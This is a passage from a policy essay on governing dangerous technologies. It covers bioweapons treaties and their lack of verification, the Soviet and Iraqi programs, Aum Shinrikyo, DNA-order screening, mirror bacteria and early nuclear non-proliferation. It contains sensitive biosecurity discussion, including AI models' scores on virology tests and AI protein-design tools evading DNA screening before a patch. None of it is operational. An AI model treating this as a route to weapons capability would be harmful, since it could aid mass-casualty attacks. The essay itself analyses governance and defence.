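Destroying the declared stocks would not guarantee that the virus was gone. In 2014, workers found forgotten smallpox vials, apparently from the 1950s, in a storage room at the US National Institutes of Health in Maryland. The Soviet Union, which had proposed eradication, also secretly developed smallpox as a weapon. DNA synthesis could now let a skilled laboratory rebuild the virus without a sample. Health workers could search villages until they found no more patients, but no comparable search can show that nobody has the virus or could make it. Because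 countries stopped routine vaccination after eradication, most people alive today have no immunity.

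## Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapons and has 189 member states, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped write the treaty and secretly broke it by developing smallpox as a weapon. Even so, no state is known to have carried out a large biological attack since the Second World War, and small groups have killed very few people with disease. The Convention may not be the reason, because biological weapons are also hard to make and of limited use to most armies.

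### What the Convention forbids and what it lacks

The guide *Biological Weapons Convention*, from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), sets out what the Convention requires of its members. Members must never develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons, must destroy any they have, and must not help anyone else get them. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned the use of such weapons in war, and in 1996 the Convention's members agreed that it also forbids their use.

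The Convention defines what it bans by purpose instead of listing particular germs. A laboratory may keep a dangerous pathogen to develop a vaccine but not to make a weapon. The ban therefore covers new discoveries automatically. However, cheating is hard to detect because the same building and equipment can serve either purpose.

Britain wrote the first draft, and warned in 1968 that "no verification is possible" in the usual sense of the word. It proposed that the UN Secretary-General at least investigate alleged attacks. According to Filippa Lentzos's *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2019), written for the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR, the superpowers greatly weakened these arrangements. Under the final text, a member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council. The United States, Russia, China, France and Britain can each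 veto an investigation of themselves or their allies.

Russia was the first to seek such an investigation, in 2022, when it accused Ukraine and the United States of prohibited biological activities. Arms Control Today's *Russia Loses Bid for UN Probe of Ukraine, United States* (2022) reports that only Russia and China voted for the proposal. Three members voted against it and ten abstained. It needed nine votes, so it would have failed even if no member had a veto.

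Members can also call a meeting to discuss a suspicion. Cuba did this in 1997, after accusing the United States of releasing insects that destroyed potato crops. Many delegations were satisfied with how the meeting went, but it reached no verdict.

A support unit in Geneva organizes meetings and collects annual reports on members' laboratories, vaccine factories and disease outbreaks. It has a staff of four, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). Even in the record year, when 113 members sent reports, about 40% sent nothing. The unit has no power to check whether the reports are true.

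### The Soviet program

The Soviet Union, one of the Convention's three depositary governments, ran the largest biological weapons program in the world. In 1973, a year after signing the treaty, it set up an agency called Biopreparat to run much of the program behind a civilian front. *Biological Weapons*, a page by the Federation of American Scientists, puts the whole program at 25,000 to 32,000 people in 20 to 30 laboratories and institutes. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, gave a figure about twice as high.

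In April 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory and raised the matter with Moscow the next year. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The KGB had seized hospital records, and the Soviet Union could have vetoed any Security Council investigation. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented the meat explanation in the United States, where some leading scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found it plausible.

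Meselson later led the research that disproved it. He and his colleagues went to the city after the Soviet Union collapsed and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military laboratory, and farm animals had died farther along the same line. The study appeared in 1994, fifteen years after the outbreak.

By then Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, had exposed the wider program after defecting to Britain in 1989. The American and British governments pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about it in private, and then Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the outbreak. In 1992 Russia acknowledged that the program had existed and agreed to exchange visits with the United States and Britain. The visits ended after three rounds, before the visitors could establish whether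 Russia was complying.

The Convention therefore failed to prevent or detect its most serious violation. It did let the American and British governments hold Russia to a legal promise, but the Soviet Union's economic and political collapse probably did more to shrink the program. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarizes a book by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, calls the present situation "ambiguous and unsatisfactory". The United States says that Russia still has an offensive program, and Russia denies it.

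American deception may have encouraged the Soviet Union to cheat. In the late 1960s, the US government spread false information implying that it had a secret biological weapons program. Leitenberg and Zilinskas think this may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped. Inspections in both countries might have corrected that belief, though the Soviet government of the 1970s was very unlikely to allow them.

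### Iraq and Aum Shinrikyo

Iraq's program faced far more intrusive inspections. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council ordered it to give up its biological, chemical and long-range missile programs and sent inspectors with sweeping powers. Despite severe economic sanctions, Iraq obstructed and deceived the inspectors and did not admit to an offensive biological program until 1995, according to the encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention*. By then, the inspectors had found purchases that Iraq could not explain. After Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected that August, Iraq also admitted that it had loaded biological agents into bombs and missile warheads.

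The inspectors left in 1998. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded, partly because their intelligence agencies believed that Iraq had revived the program, but search teams found no biological weapons. Inspection had been slow, but it was more reliable than the intelligence that replaced it. It also depended on enforcement by a few powerful states that had just defeated Iraq and could keep the sanctions in place, so no one could have imposed it on the Soviet Union.

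Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, is the closest historical example of Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual". Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that the world was about to end, and the cult tried to kill large numbers of people. It had around 10,000 members in Japan, a lot of money and several trained scientists. From 1990 onward it attempted several biological attacks, none of which is known to have killed anyone. It then turned to sarin, a chemical nerve agent, and killed about 20 people in two attacks, in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

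Aum's failure is good evidence that money, scientists and murderous intent were not enough for a successful biological attack in the early 1990s. It does little to show that the authorities had the danger under control. Neighbors had complained about foul smells from one of the biological attempts, but the police did not uncover the program until after the subway attack. Japan belonged to the Convention, which requires members to prevent such work on their territory but lets each government decide how.

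### The failed protocol

Suspicions about Iraq and the Soviet Union led the members to look again at verification in 1991. A group of government experts examined 21 possible measures, such as inspections and declarations of relevant sites. They found that none would be sufficient alone but some could work in combination.

In 1995 negotiators began drafting a protocol whose main parts were declarations of relevant laboratories, routine visits to them, and investigations at short notice anywhere a member suspected a violation. Several governments held practice inspections, but these did not win over the protocol's opponents. By 1999 the draft was 310 pages long and full of brackets marking disputed text. The chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, offered a compromise in March 2001.

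In July the United States rejected the protocol. American officials argued that methods from other arms treaties did not suit biology, and that the protocol would harm biodefense research, the drug industry and export controls. The talks collapsed. Several other governments that had also wanted a weak protocol took the opportunity to blame the United States alone.

### The negotiations in 2026

The members put verification back on the agenda in 2022, when they created a working group on strengthening the Convention. The group covers seven subjects, including verification, and is to report to a review conference in 2027. By the end of August 2026 it had spent 55 working days and had five left, from December 7 to 11. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports the support unit's calculation that negotiators had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5%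 of the text.

The talks are further from success than that percentage suggests. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block the report, and states can withdraw their agreement to individual paragraphs if the whole report fails. Iran and Russia have raised the most objections in recent sessions, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Members also disagree about exports. Some want easier access to biological materials and technology for peaceful uses, while others want to keep the right to refuse, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Unlike the Montreal Protocol's members, who can tighten its limits by a two-thirds vote, the biological negotiators cannot outvote a holdout.

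Even complete success in December would not produce an inspectorate. The draft report would set up one body to review scientific developments and another to organize aid for peaceful biology. Its provisions on verification mainly settle what further discussions would cover. VERTIC's *Trust & Verify* (2025) describes a more ambitious plan, proposed by the United States and ten other countries in December 2024, for an organization that would visit laboratories and investigate alleged attacks. Kazakhstan proposed a rival agency, which Russia supported provided it reported to the Security Council. By August 2026, American negotiators were questioning the words "legally binding" in the draft's text on verification.

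### A ban with inspectors

Unlike the biological treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires its members to declare their stockpiles and relevant factories, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects them. OPCW (2024) budgeted about €33.9 million for verification and inspections in 2025. The biological treaty's entire budget was just over $2.1 million in 2024, according to a UN brochure on that treaty.

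In July 2023 the OPCW confirmed that the United States had destroyed the last of its chemical weapons. Inspectors had by then verified the destruction of all the stockpiles that members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. The biological treaty has no comparable record of verified destruction.

But chemical weapons have killed many more people than biological weapons since 1997. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb the country. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals for destruction, but its forces kept using chemical weapons. OPCW investigators found that a chlorine attack on the town of Douma killed 43 people in 2018.

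The OPCW confirmed in September 2017 that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile of about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. Less than six months later, somebody used a Russian-developed nerve agent against the former spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence. The United States, the Netherlands and Germany have since accused Russia of using chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops. OPCW laboratories found a riot-control agent, which the treaty forbids as a weapon, in samples from the front, but the organization has not said who used it. Russia denies all the accusations. In July 2025 Ukraine asked for an investigation with the power to assign blame, according to a Reuters report reprinted in CBW Magazine (2025).

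Inspection made it much harder to keep a large declared arsenal and produced evidence harder to dismiss than one government's accusation. Inspectors could not find everything that states hid or punish the states that used it. Russia protected Syria in the Security Council and in 2017 vetoed renewing a joint UN–OPCW team that had been identifying attackers. The next year, a majority of OPCW members voted to let the organization name attackers itself. Dispersed authority helped here because a second body could continue the work after a veto stopped the first.

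Biological inspectors could not copy the most successful part of this system. Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium, and chemical inspectors can weigh a stockpile, but germs multiply, so a small hidden sample matters more than the quantity a state has destroyed. Investigating suspicious events would be more useful. Outsiders who reached Sverdlovsk in 1979 could have tested the contaminated-meat explanation within weeks. The UN Secretary-General has a procedure for investigating alleged biological attacks without the Security Council's approval, but when UNIDIR reviewed it in 2019, nobody had used it to investigate a biological attack. The procedure also covers only alleged use, not secret production.

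### Why biological attacks have been rare

About 25 states may have had offensive biological programs over the past century, most of them small and short-lived. Japan attacked Chinese towns with disease during the Second World War, and no state has made a biological attack on that scale since. Among private attackers, followers of a religious sect in Oregon contaminated food in 1984 and made 751 people ill, none of whom died. Letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army biodefense laboratory, who killed himself before prosecutors could charge him.

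States may hold back from biological weapons because they regard disease as an illegitimate weapon. The researcher Jean Pascal Zanders notes in VERTIC's bulletin that no state will admit to having an offensive program. He adds that no party to the Geneva Protocol has broken its promise not to use biological weapons, whereas several have used chemical ones. (Japan had not ratified the Protocol when it used biological weapons in China.) But the Soviet Union found tens of thousands of people willing to work on biological weapons, so the norm against them did little to prevent secret preparation. The norm also doesn't easily explain why chemical attacks are more common, since the world condemns those too and has inspectors to look for chemical weapons.

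**Low military usefulness.** Disease acts slowly and unpredictably and can spread to the attacker's own side, while a chemical weapon can clear a trench the same day. This explains the difference between the records of biological and chemical weapons better than the norm does. It also fits the American decision to give up biological weapons in 1969, three years before the Convention. President Richard Nixon's advisers thought that nuclear weapons made them unnecessary, and that developing them further would mainly help poorer countries obtain a cheap means of mass killing. The Soviet military disagreed and prepared biological weapons for long-range missiles. The argument also does not apply to a group that wants to kill indiscriminately.

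**Technical difficulty.** Aum's failures are the best evidence for this explanation. The anthrax letters also fit it, if the FBI was right that the sender was a specialist with access to a government laboratory. Difficulty explains little about the superpowers, because both solved the technical problems.

**Deterrence.** Iraq had biological weapons ready in the 1991 war but did not use them. President George H. W. Bush had threatened severe retaliation if Iraq used them. Iraq had earlier used chemical weapons against Iran and its own Kurdish population, neither of which could threaten similar retaliation. But deterrence works only on attackers who fear punishment and expect to be identified, and the investigation of the 2001 anthrax attacks took almost seven years to reach its main suspect.

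**Luck** could explain why the Convention's first 50 years passed without a catastrophic biological attack. Even if the risk had been 2% a year, there would have been a 36% chance of no such attack in that time.

These explanations are compatible, and different ones probably matter for states and for small groups. They differ most in what they predict as the technology gets easier:

| Explanation | States | Small groups |
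|---|---|---|
| Norm | Restraint continues while states still value their reputations | Little protection against people who reject the norm |
| Low military usefulness | Restraint continues unless the weapons become easier to control | No protection against indiscriminate killers |
| Technical difficulty | Poorer states gain abilities that only rich ones had | More attempts succeed |
| Deterrence | Restraint continues if victims can identify the attacker | Little effect on people willing to die |
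| Luck | An attack may come even without new technology | The risk rises with the number of people able to attack |

AI is already testing the third explanation. In UNODA's *The Biological Weapons Convention at 50* (2025), a South Korean official wrote that small laboratories can now do what once took "vast resources and State-level capacity". This is an assertion rather than a measurement, and the experimental results are less consistent. In the *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), OpenAI's o3 model correctly answered 43.8% of difficult questions about laboratory problems, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialties.

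Having the right answer doesn't mean a beginner can do the laboratory work. In a trial published in February 2026, the research group Active Site gave 153 beginners eight weeks to carry out harmless laboratory tasks. About 5% of those with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual steps. The trial used models from mid-2025, which are now far behind the best, so it probably understates what a beginner could do with AI in December 2026. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026) notes that several developers added safeguards to models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

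AI therefore seems to be reducing the need for expert knowledge faster than the need for practical skill. If the difficulty of making biological weapons has been the main protection against groups like Aum, the danger from them will grow even if every state obeys the Convention. Inspectors visiting declared government laboratories would be unlikely to find such a group, but national police might, and so might the laboratories and companies that supply what it needs.

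## Risky biology: restraint by scientists and DNA suppliers

Most modern biology takes place in university laboratories and companies that arms inspectors would not visit. Scientists have sometimes agreed among themselves to stop dangerous experiments, and most large suppliers of synthetic DNA check orders for dangerous sequences. No other group working with a dangerous technology has come closer to governing itself. This self-governance has worked best where funders or governments backed it and few people stood to gain from breaking the rules.

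### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumors in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the bacteria could escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974, he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of work. One would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses. The eleven had no power to enforce the moratorium, but nobody is known to have broken it in the seven months it lasted.

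The letter also called for an international meeting, which took place at the Asilomar conference center in California on February 24–27, 1975. About 140 people attended, mostly biologists from the United States and about a dozen other countries, along with a few lawyers and 16 journalists. The participants agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that increased with the estimated risk. These included physical precautions, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and biological ones, such as using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They also agreed to keep postponing a few experiments, including any with DNA from the most dangerous pathogens.

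In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made the agreement binding by issuing guidelines that every institution receiving its recombinant DNA grants had to follow. NIH enforced them against Martin Cline, a Los Angeles doctor who lost some of his federal grants after putting recombinant DNA into two patients in Israel and Italy in 1980 without his university's approval. The guidelines did not bind private companies, though most said they would comply. Britain set up its own advisory group, and the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months before passing its own rules.

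Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists at Asilomar had made public policy in private. Berg, Baltimore and three other scientists organized the meeting and wrote its official report, *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*. They left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. Defenders reply that only specialists understood the risks, that journalists watched the discussions, and that the participants restricted their own work. The rules also proved stricter than necessary, and NIH began to relax them in 1978.

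This is a good answer to the charge that the scientists were too easy on themselves, but it does not justify leaving everyone else out. The Cambridge city government appointed a panel of non-specialist residents, who heard evidence for months and then allowed the research with a few extra safeguards, so outsiders were evidently able to judge it.

Recombinant DNA turned out to be much less dangerous than the scientists had feared, so Asilomar does not show that their rules would have contained a severe hazard. It is still good evidence that researchers will pause work when respected colleagues ask them to.

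### Pauses in influenza research

The H5N1 bird flu virus has killed about half the people with confirmed infections but rarely spreads from person to person. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The researchers wanted to know whether the virus could start a pandemic, but critics thought the experiments might cause one.

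In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work, and later extended it to about a year. No signatory is known to have broken it. But Fouchier's and Kawaoka's teams already had their results, which journals published in full in 2012. The researchers also decided for themselves when to resume, although they said that scientists in countries without settled rules, including the United States, should wait.

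The US government imposed the next pause in October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and influenza at federal laboratories. It stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more easily spread in mammals. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and began reviewing such projects case by case.

A funding rule can work without a world authority because a few agencies pay for much of the research. But it does not bind private or foreign laboratories that don't take the agencies' money, and it depends on how the funder defines dangerous work. In 2016 NIH decided that the pause did not cover bat coronavirus experiments it was funding, through an American nonprofit, at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Critics have disputed that decision ever since. NIH was judging research it had chosen to support, a conflict of interest much like the one at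 Asilomar.

In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered another funding pause and gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) 120 days to replace the policy on dangerous research. According to Legis1 (2026), the Congressional Research Service could not determine in July 2026 whether OSTP had done so.

### He Jiankui's edited babies

Scientists also widely agreed that nobody should yet create a baby from an edited embryo, because the changes would pass to later generations and might do unforeseen harm. UN News (2015) reported that the bioethics committee of UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, opposed any editing that would alter a patient's descendants. The organizers of an international summit in Washington the same year called it irresponsible to go ahead without good evidence of safety and broad public agreement.

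In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, China, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable the gene *CCR5* to protect them from HIV. A third child was born later. He expected praise, which makes this a real case of the unilateralist's curse.

Even a very strong norm can fail when many teams are able to break it, because only one has to. Several American scientists knew or suspected what He Jiankui was doing. Some advised him against it, but none made it public, and no international body was responsible for receiving such a warning. The news came out when a journalist found the trial in a Chinese registry.

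The scientific community could not punish He, but China's government did. Its existing rules against implanting edited embryos carried weak penalties, so a court convicted him of practicing medicine illegally and sentenced him to three years in prison. China later made implanting edited embryos a crime. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and nobody is known to have repeated it. The norm therefore survived one violation, but only because the harm was limited to three children. If He had released a contagious virus instead, punishing him afterward would not have protected anyone.

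### How DNA suppliers screen orders

Many laboratories buy DNA instead of making it. A customer sends a DNA sequence to a company, which builds the molecule and mails it. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* had a short, harmless piece of smallpox DNA delivered to his home, showing how little the companies checked their orders.

In 2009 five large DNA suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Under a shared protocol, its members compare each order with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms, and a biologist examines any worrying match. They also check the customer's identity and whether they have a legitimate reason to want the material. Two of the founders had earlier proposed a cheaper, largely automated check. Competitors objected to this weaker standard, and the consortium's protocol kept the human review.

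The consortium has long estimated that its members account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. But a buyer refused by several companies can still try one that does not screen. Wide membership also does not guarantee good screening. In 2023, MIT researchers tested the industry with disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers shipped them.

Companies that screen DNA orders bear a cost that careless competitors avoid. If one order in twenty triggers an alarm and a biologist spends an hour on each alarm, at $60 an hour, the average cost is $3 per order. That is 1% of a $300 order but 10% of a $30 one. As DNA becomes cheaper, screening takes up a larger share of the price unless it becomes cheaper too. A company that skips screening can also deliver faster and does not turn customers away.

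Free software has reduced this advantage. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) lists three free and open-source screening tools and finds that many companies want the government to make screening mandatory. Responsible suppliers have a commercial reason to support such a law, because it would impose the same costs on their competitors. Benchtop machines that print DNA are harder to deal with, since a laboratory that owns one no longer has to send each order to a supplier.

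### A gap in the screening software

Screening works by recognizing sequences that resemble known dangers. In October 2025, a team led by researchers at Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI tools for designing proteins could weaken this defense. The team used such tools to generate tens of thousands of altered versions of harmful proteins, and the suppliers' screening software failed to flag many of them. The researchers made none of the proteins, so they did not learn how many would have been harmful.

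The team had found the problem in 2023 and kept it secret while working with the developers of the screening software to fix it, as computer security researchers do with software flaws. After the updates, the tools caught on average about 97% of the altered sequences judged most likely to work. The team published its findings but gave the sensitive data to an independent biosecurity organization, which decides who may see that data.

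This was a success for decentralized governance. Competing companies, academic researchers and a nonprofit repaired a shared weakness within months, without a government order. They could do this because only a few organizations make the software and honest researchers found the gap first. The repair did not affect suppliers that do not screen.

### From voluntary screening to law

The US government has been moving unsteadily toward compulsory screening for more than fifteen years. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes the voluntary guidance it published in 2010 and revised in 2023. In April 2024 OSTP issued a framework that, like the rules after Asilomar, set conditions on federal funding. Scientists with federal life-science grants had to buy synthetic DNA, and machines that make it, only from companies that screened, according to ASPR's *2024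 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

In May 2025 Trump ordered OSTP to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. More than 400 days later, US Senator Ossoff (2026) wrote to OSTP that it was still unclear whether a new version existed. In September 2026 the government was still promising an update on its page about the framework. The order was meant to strengthen the rule, but it left suppliers unsure which rule applied.

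A law could cover private customers as well. Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) describes a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026. The bill would have the Secretary of Commerce require suppliers to screen orders and customers. In June, scientists, technologists and former White House officials called for mandatory screening and recordkeeping, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

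Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require companies selling synthetic DNA in the European Union to screen. The European Parliament and the member states must approve the proposal before it becomes law.

None of these governments can command a foreign supplier, but they can close their markets to it. The opinion article *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* argues that American rules would effectively set global standards, because Chinese companies would have to screen orders if they wanted to sell in the world's largest market for synthetic DNA. Trade restrictions helped the Montreal Protocol in the same way. But a small supplier that never sells to Americans or Europeans would lose nothing by ignoring the rules, and someone seeking dangerous DNA may need only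 one such supplier.

### The warning about mirror life

Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse every such molecule. Nobody has made one, and most experts think it is 10 to 30 years away.

Several laboratories once wanted to build mirror cells. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded a multimillion-dollar grant to a team that hoped to "design, construct and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", according to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026). Public funders in China and Europe also supported work toward mirror cells. Kate Adamala, a biochemist at the University of Minnesota who had worked toward making one, told Zimmer (2024) that the idea was "inherently incredibly cool".

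In December 2024, Adamala and 37 other scientists, two of them Nobel laureates, warned that nobody should make mirror bacteria. Most of the group had started out skeptical of the danger, according to *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, by Adamala, Agashe and colleagues. The immune system recognizes invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so mirror bacteria that entered the body through a small wound might multiply unchecked. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect them, and many other predators might be unable to digest them. The bacteria could still find food, since some common nutrients have no left- or right-handed form. The scientists could not rule out fatal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

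They also doubted that safeguards would help for long. A laboratory could make mirror bacteria dependent on a nutrient not found in nature, but the bacteria might evolve to live without it, or someone might remove the safeguard. Medicines could protect some people and crops but could not clear the bacteria from soils and oceans.

Some scientists think the danger from mirror cells is exaggerated. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies and that several common antibiotics should work on mirror cells. He expects drug-resistant natural pathogens to be a greater threat. Participants at a US National Academies workshop in September 2025 also disagreed about the risk, and several wanted more evidence on how immune systems would respond, according to the Academies'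 *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). Researchers can study those responses without building a mirror organism, by using individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce.

### What scientists and governments did next

The warning changed scientists' research goals. Two of its authors wrote in Think Global Health in 2025 that, as far as their group knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. Zadeh reports in *The Doomsday Organism* that by April of that year, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. They had drafted the statement at a meeting at Asilomar, fifty years after the first meeting there.

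Funders and official bodies have responded more unevenly:

- **Funders.** Several American funders have said that they will not pay for attempts to create mirror life. Britain's public research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse.
- **Academies.** The National Academies' workshop reached no consensus, and one of its planners called it premature to identify measures for reducing the risk. Ireland found in February 2026 that no major scientific body had put a moratorium in place.
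- **International bodies.** UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* brief calls for clear "red lines" well before such an organism becomes feasible. Neither body can bind a government.
- **Governments.** In July 2026 the legal proposals were still under discussion. They included a ban through the Biological Weapons Convention and limits on how much mirror DNA a company may make and sell.

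Experts who agree that the danger deserves attention disagree about whether to ban the research. At an October 2025 workshop, 27% of participants supported a ban on research explicitly aimed at creating mirror organisms, 31% opposed a ban and 42% were unsure, according to the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025). But 80% said that governments should already be considering rules.

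Sana Zakaria of the research organization RAND Europe told Ireland that scientists and officials often think at first that self-regulation will be enough. When her team took them through scenarios such as a political crisis leading a state to seek a new biological weapon, many decided the existing rules were inadequate. The scientists who stopped were never the people most likely to cause deliberate harm.

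### Restraint before anyone profits

A laboratory has reason to hold back from forbidden work if it expects to gain less than it would lose in reputation, funding and harm to itself. When the expected gain is close to zero, even mild disapproval is enough. As the gain grows, the penalties must grow too, and someone must be able to impose them.

Mirror bacteria have a very small b. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts them with nuclear weapons, which already existed and gave their owners a strategic advantage when experts tried to restrain them. Mirror bacteria do not exist, and most experts see little use for them. Individual mirror molecules could make long-lasting drugs, but chemists can produce them without living mirror cells. Sebastian Oehm, one of the scientists behind the 2024 warning, told BBC Science Focus that the debate is easier because the useful molecules are separate from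 the dangerous bacteria. He runs a company that works on mirror proteins, so the limit he favors would not restrict his own business.

Early restraint is also easier because no company would lose an investment, no workers depend on the product, and few people have the necessary skills. At a 2026 panel in Geneva, Adam Day of the United Nations University said that technologies often attract serious regulation only after markets depend on them (GESDA, *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1*, 2026). AI companies that promise restraint, by contrast, already have billions of dollars at stake.

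Recombinant DNA was an intermediate case. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) noted that the new techniques had no practical application yet but very probably would. Stanford had applied for a patent on them in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Genentech was founded in 1976 to commercialize them. Berg wrote in 2008 that scientists should agree on rules with the public as early as possible, because it would be too late once corporate researchers dominated a field. The norm against editing embryos now faces similar commercial pressure. In 2025 the San Francisco company Preventive announced that it had raised nearly $30 million to study whether such editing could be made safe.

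The mirror ribosome is a hard case within mirror biology. Ribosomes build proteins in every cell, and a mirror version could make mirror drugs more cheaply, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to making a mirror bacterium. Some participants in the National Academies' workshop suggested it as a red line, while other scientists see it as a useful tool that is still far from a living cell. Researchers readily gave up the mirror bacterium, which few needed, but they have not agreed to do the same with the mirror ribosome. Meanwhile, several groups are working on synthetic ribosomes for other purposes, and Oehm warns that some of the possible red lines are already eroding.

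## Nuclear weapons: limited spread under unequal powers

Governments began to negotiate over nuclear weapons only after the United States had destroyed two cities with them. Scientists have shown restraint over mirror bacteria at an earlier stage. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many officials once feared. A treaty, international inspectors and export controls helped limit the number. But the United States and, during the Cold War, the Soviet Union did much of the enforcement while keeping their own weapons.

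### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States proposed something close to central control. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for an international authority that would control the world's uranium and have a monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities. Inspecting national plants would not be enough, because a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs. If only the authority could own such plants, any national plant would be an obvious violation. Baruch also wanted to stop Security Council members from vetoing the punishment of violators.

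The superpowers disagreed about whether disarmament or controls should come first. The United States planned to keep its bombs until the control system was working, so the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and give up its bomb program while the United States was still armed. The Soviet Union wanted every state to destroy its bombs before negotiating controls, which would have left the United States disarmed with no way of checking what the Soviet Union was building. A UN commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not get past the Soviet veto in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

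*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews work that looks to nuclear history for ways to govern AI, and reports several explanations for the failure. Zaidi and Dafoe blame growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues think the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb program in August 1945, so he might have rejected a fairer version too. A world authority could have reduced each side's fear that the other would cheat, but the two sides had to overcome that fear to create the authority.

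### How far nuclear weapons spread

In March 1963, when four states had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. The political scientist Philipp Bleek has traced what states did instead, and his 2017 chronology gives roughly these totals:

| Stage | Number of states |
|---|---|
| At least explored nuclear weapons | About 30 |
| Made a serious effort to build them | About 17 |
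| Built at least one | 10 |
| Have them in 2026 | 9 |

The nine nuclear-armed states are the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them by 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine inherited Soviet warheads, which they never fully controlled, and sent them all to Russia by 1996.

Kennedy was arguing for a treaty banning nuclear tests, so his figure was a warning more than a forecast. Such a warning may also prompt efforts that keep it from coming true. The small number of nuclear states therefore does not by itself show that any policy worked.

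### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors

Boudreaux and colleagues argue that an agreement became possible only when the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading further. The superpowers led the negotiations on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which entered into force in 1970. It has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026).

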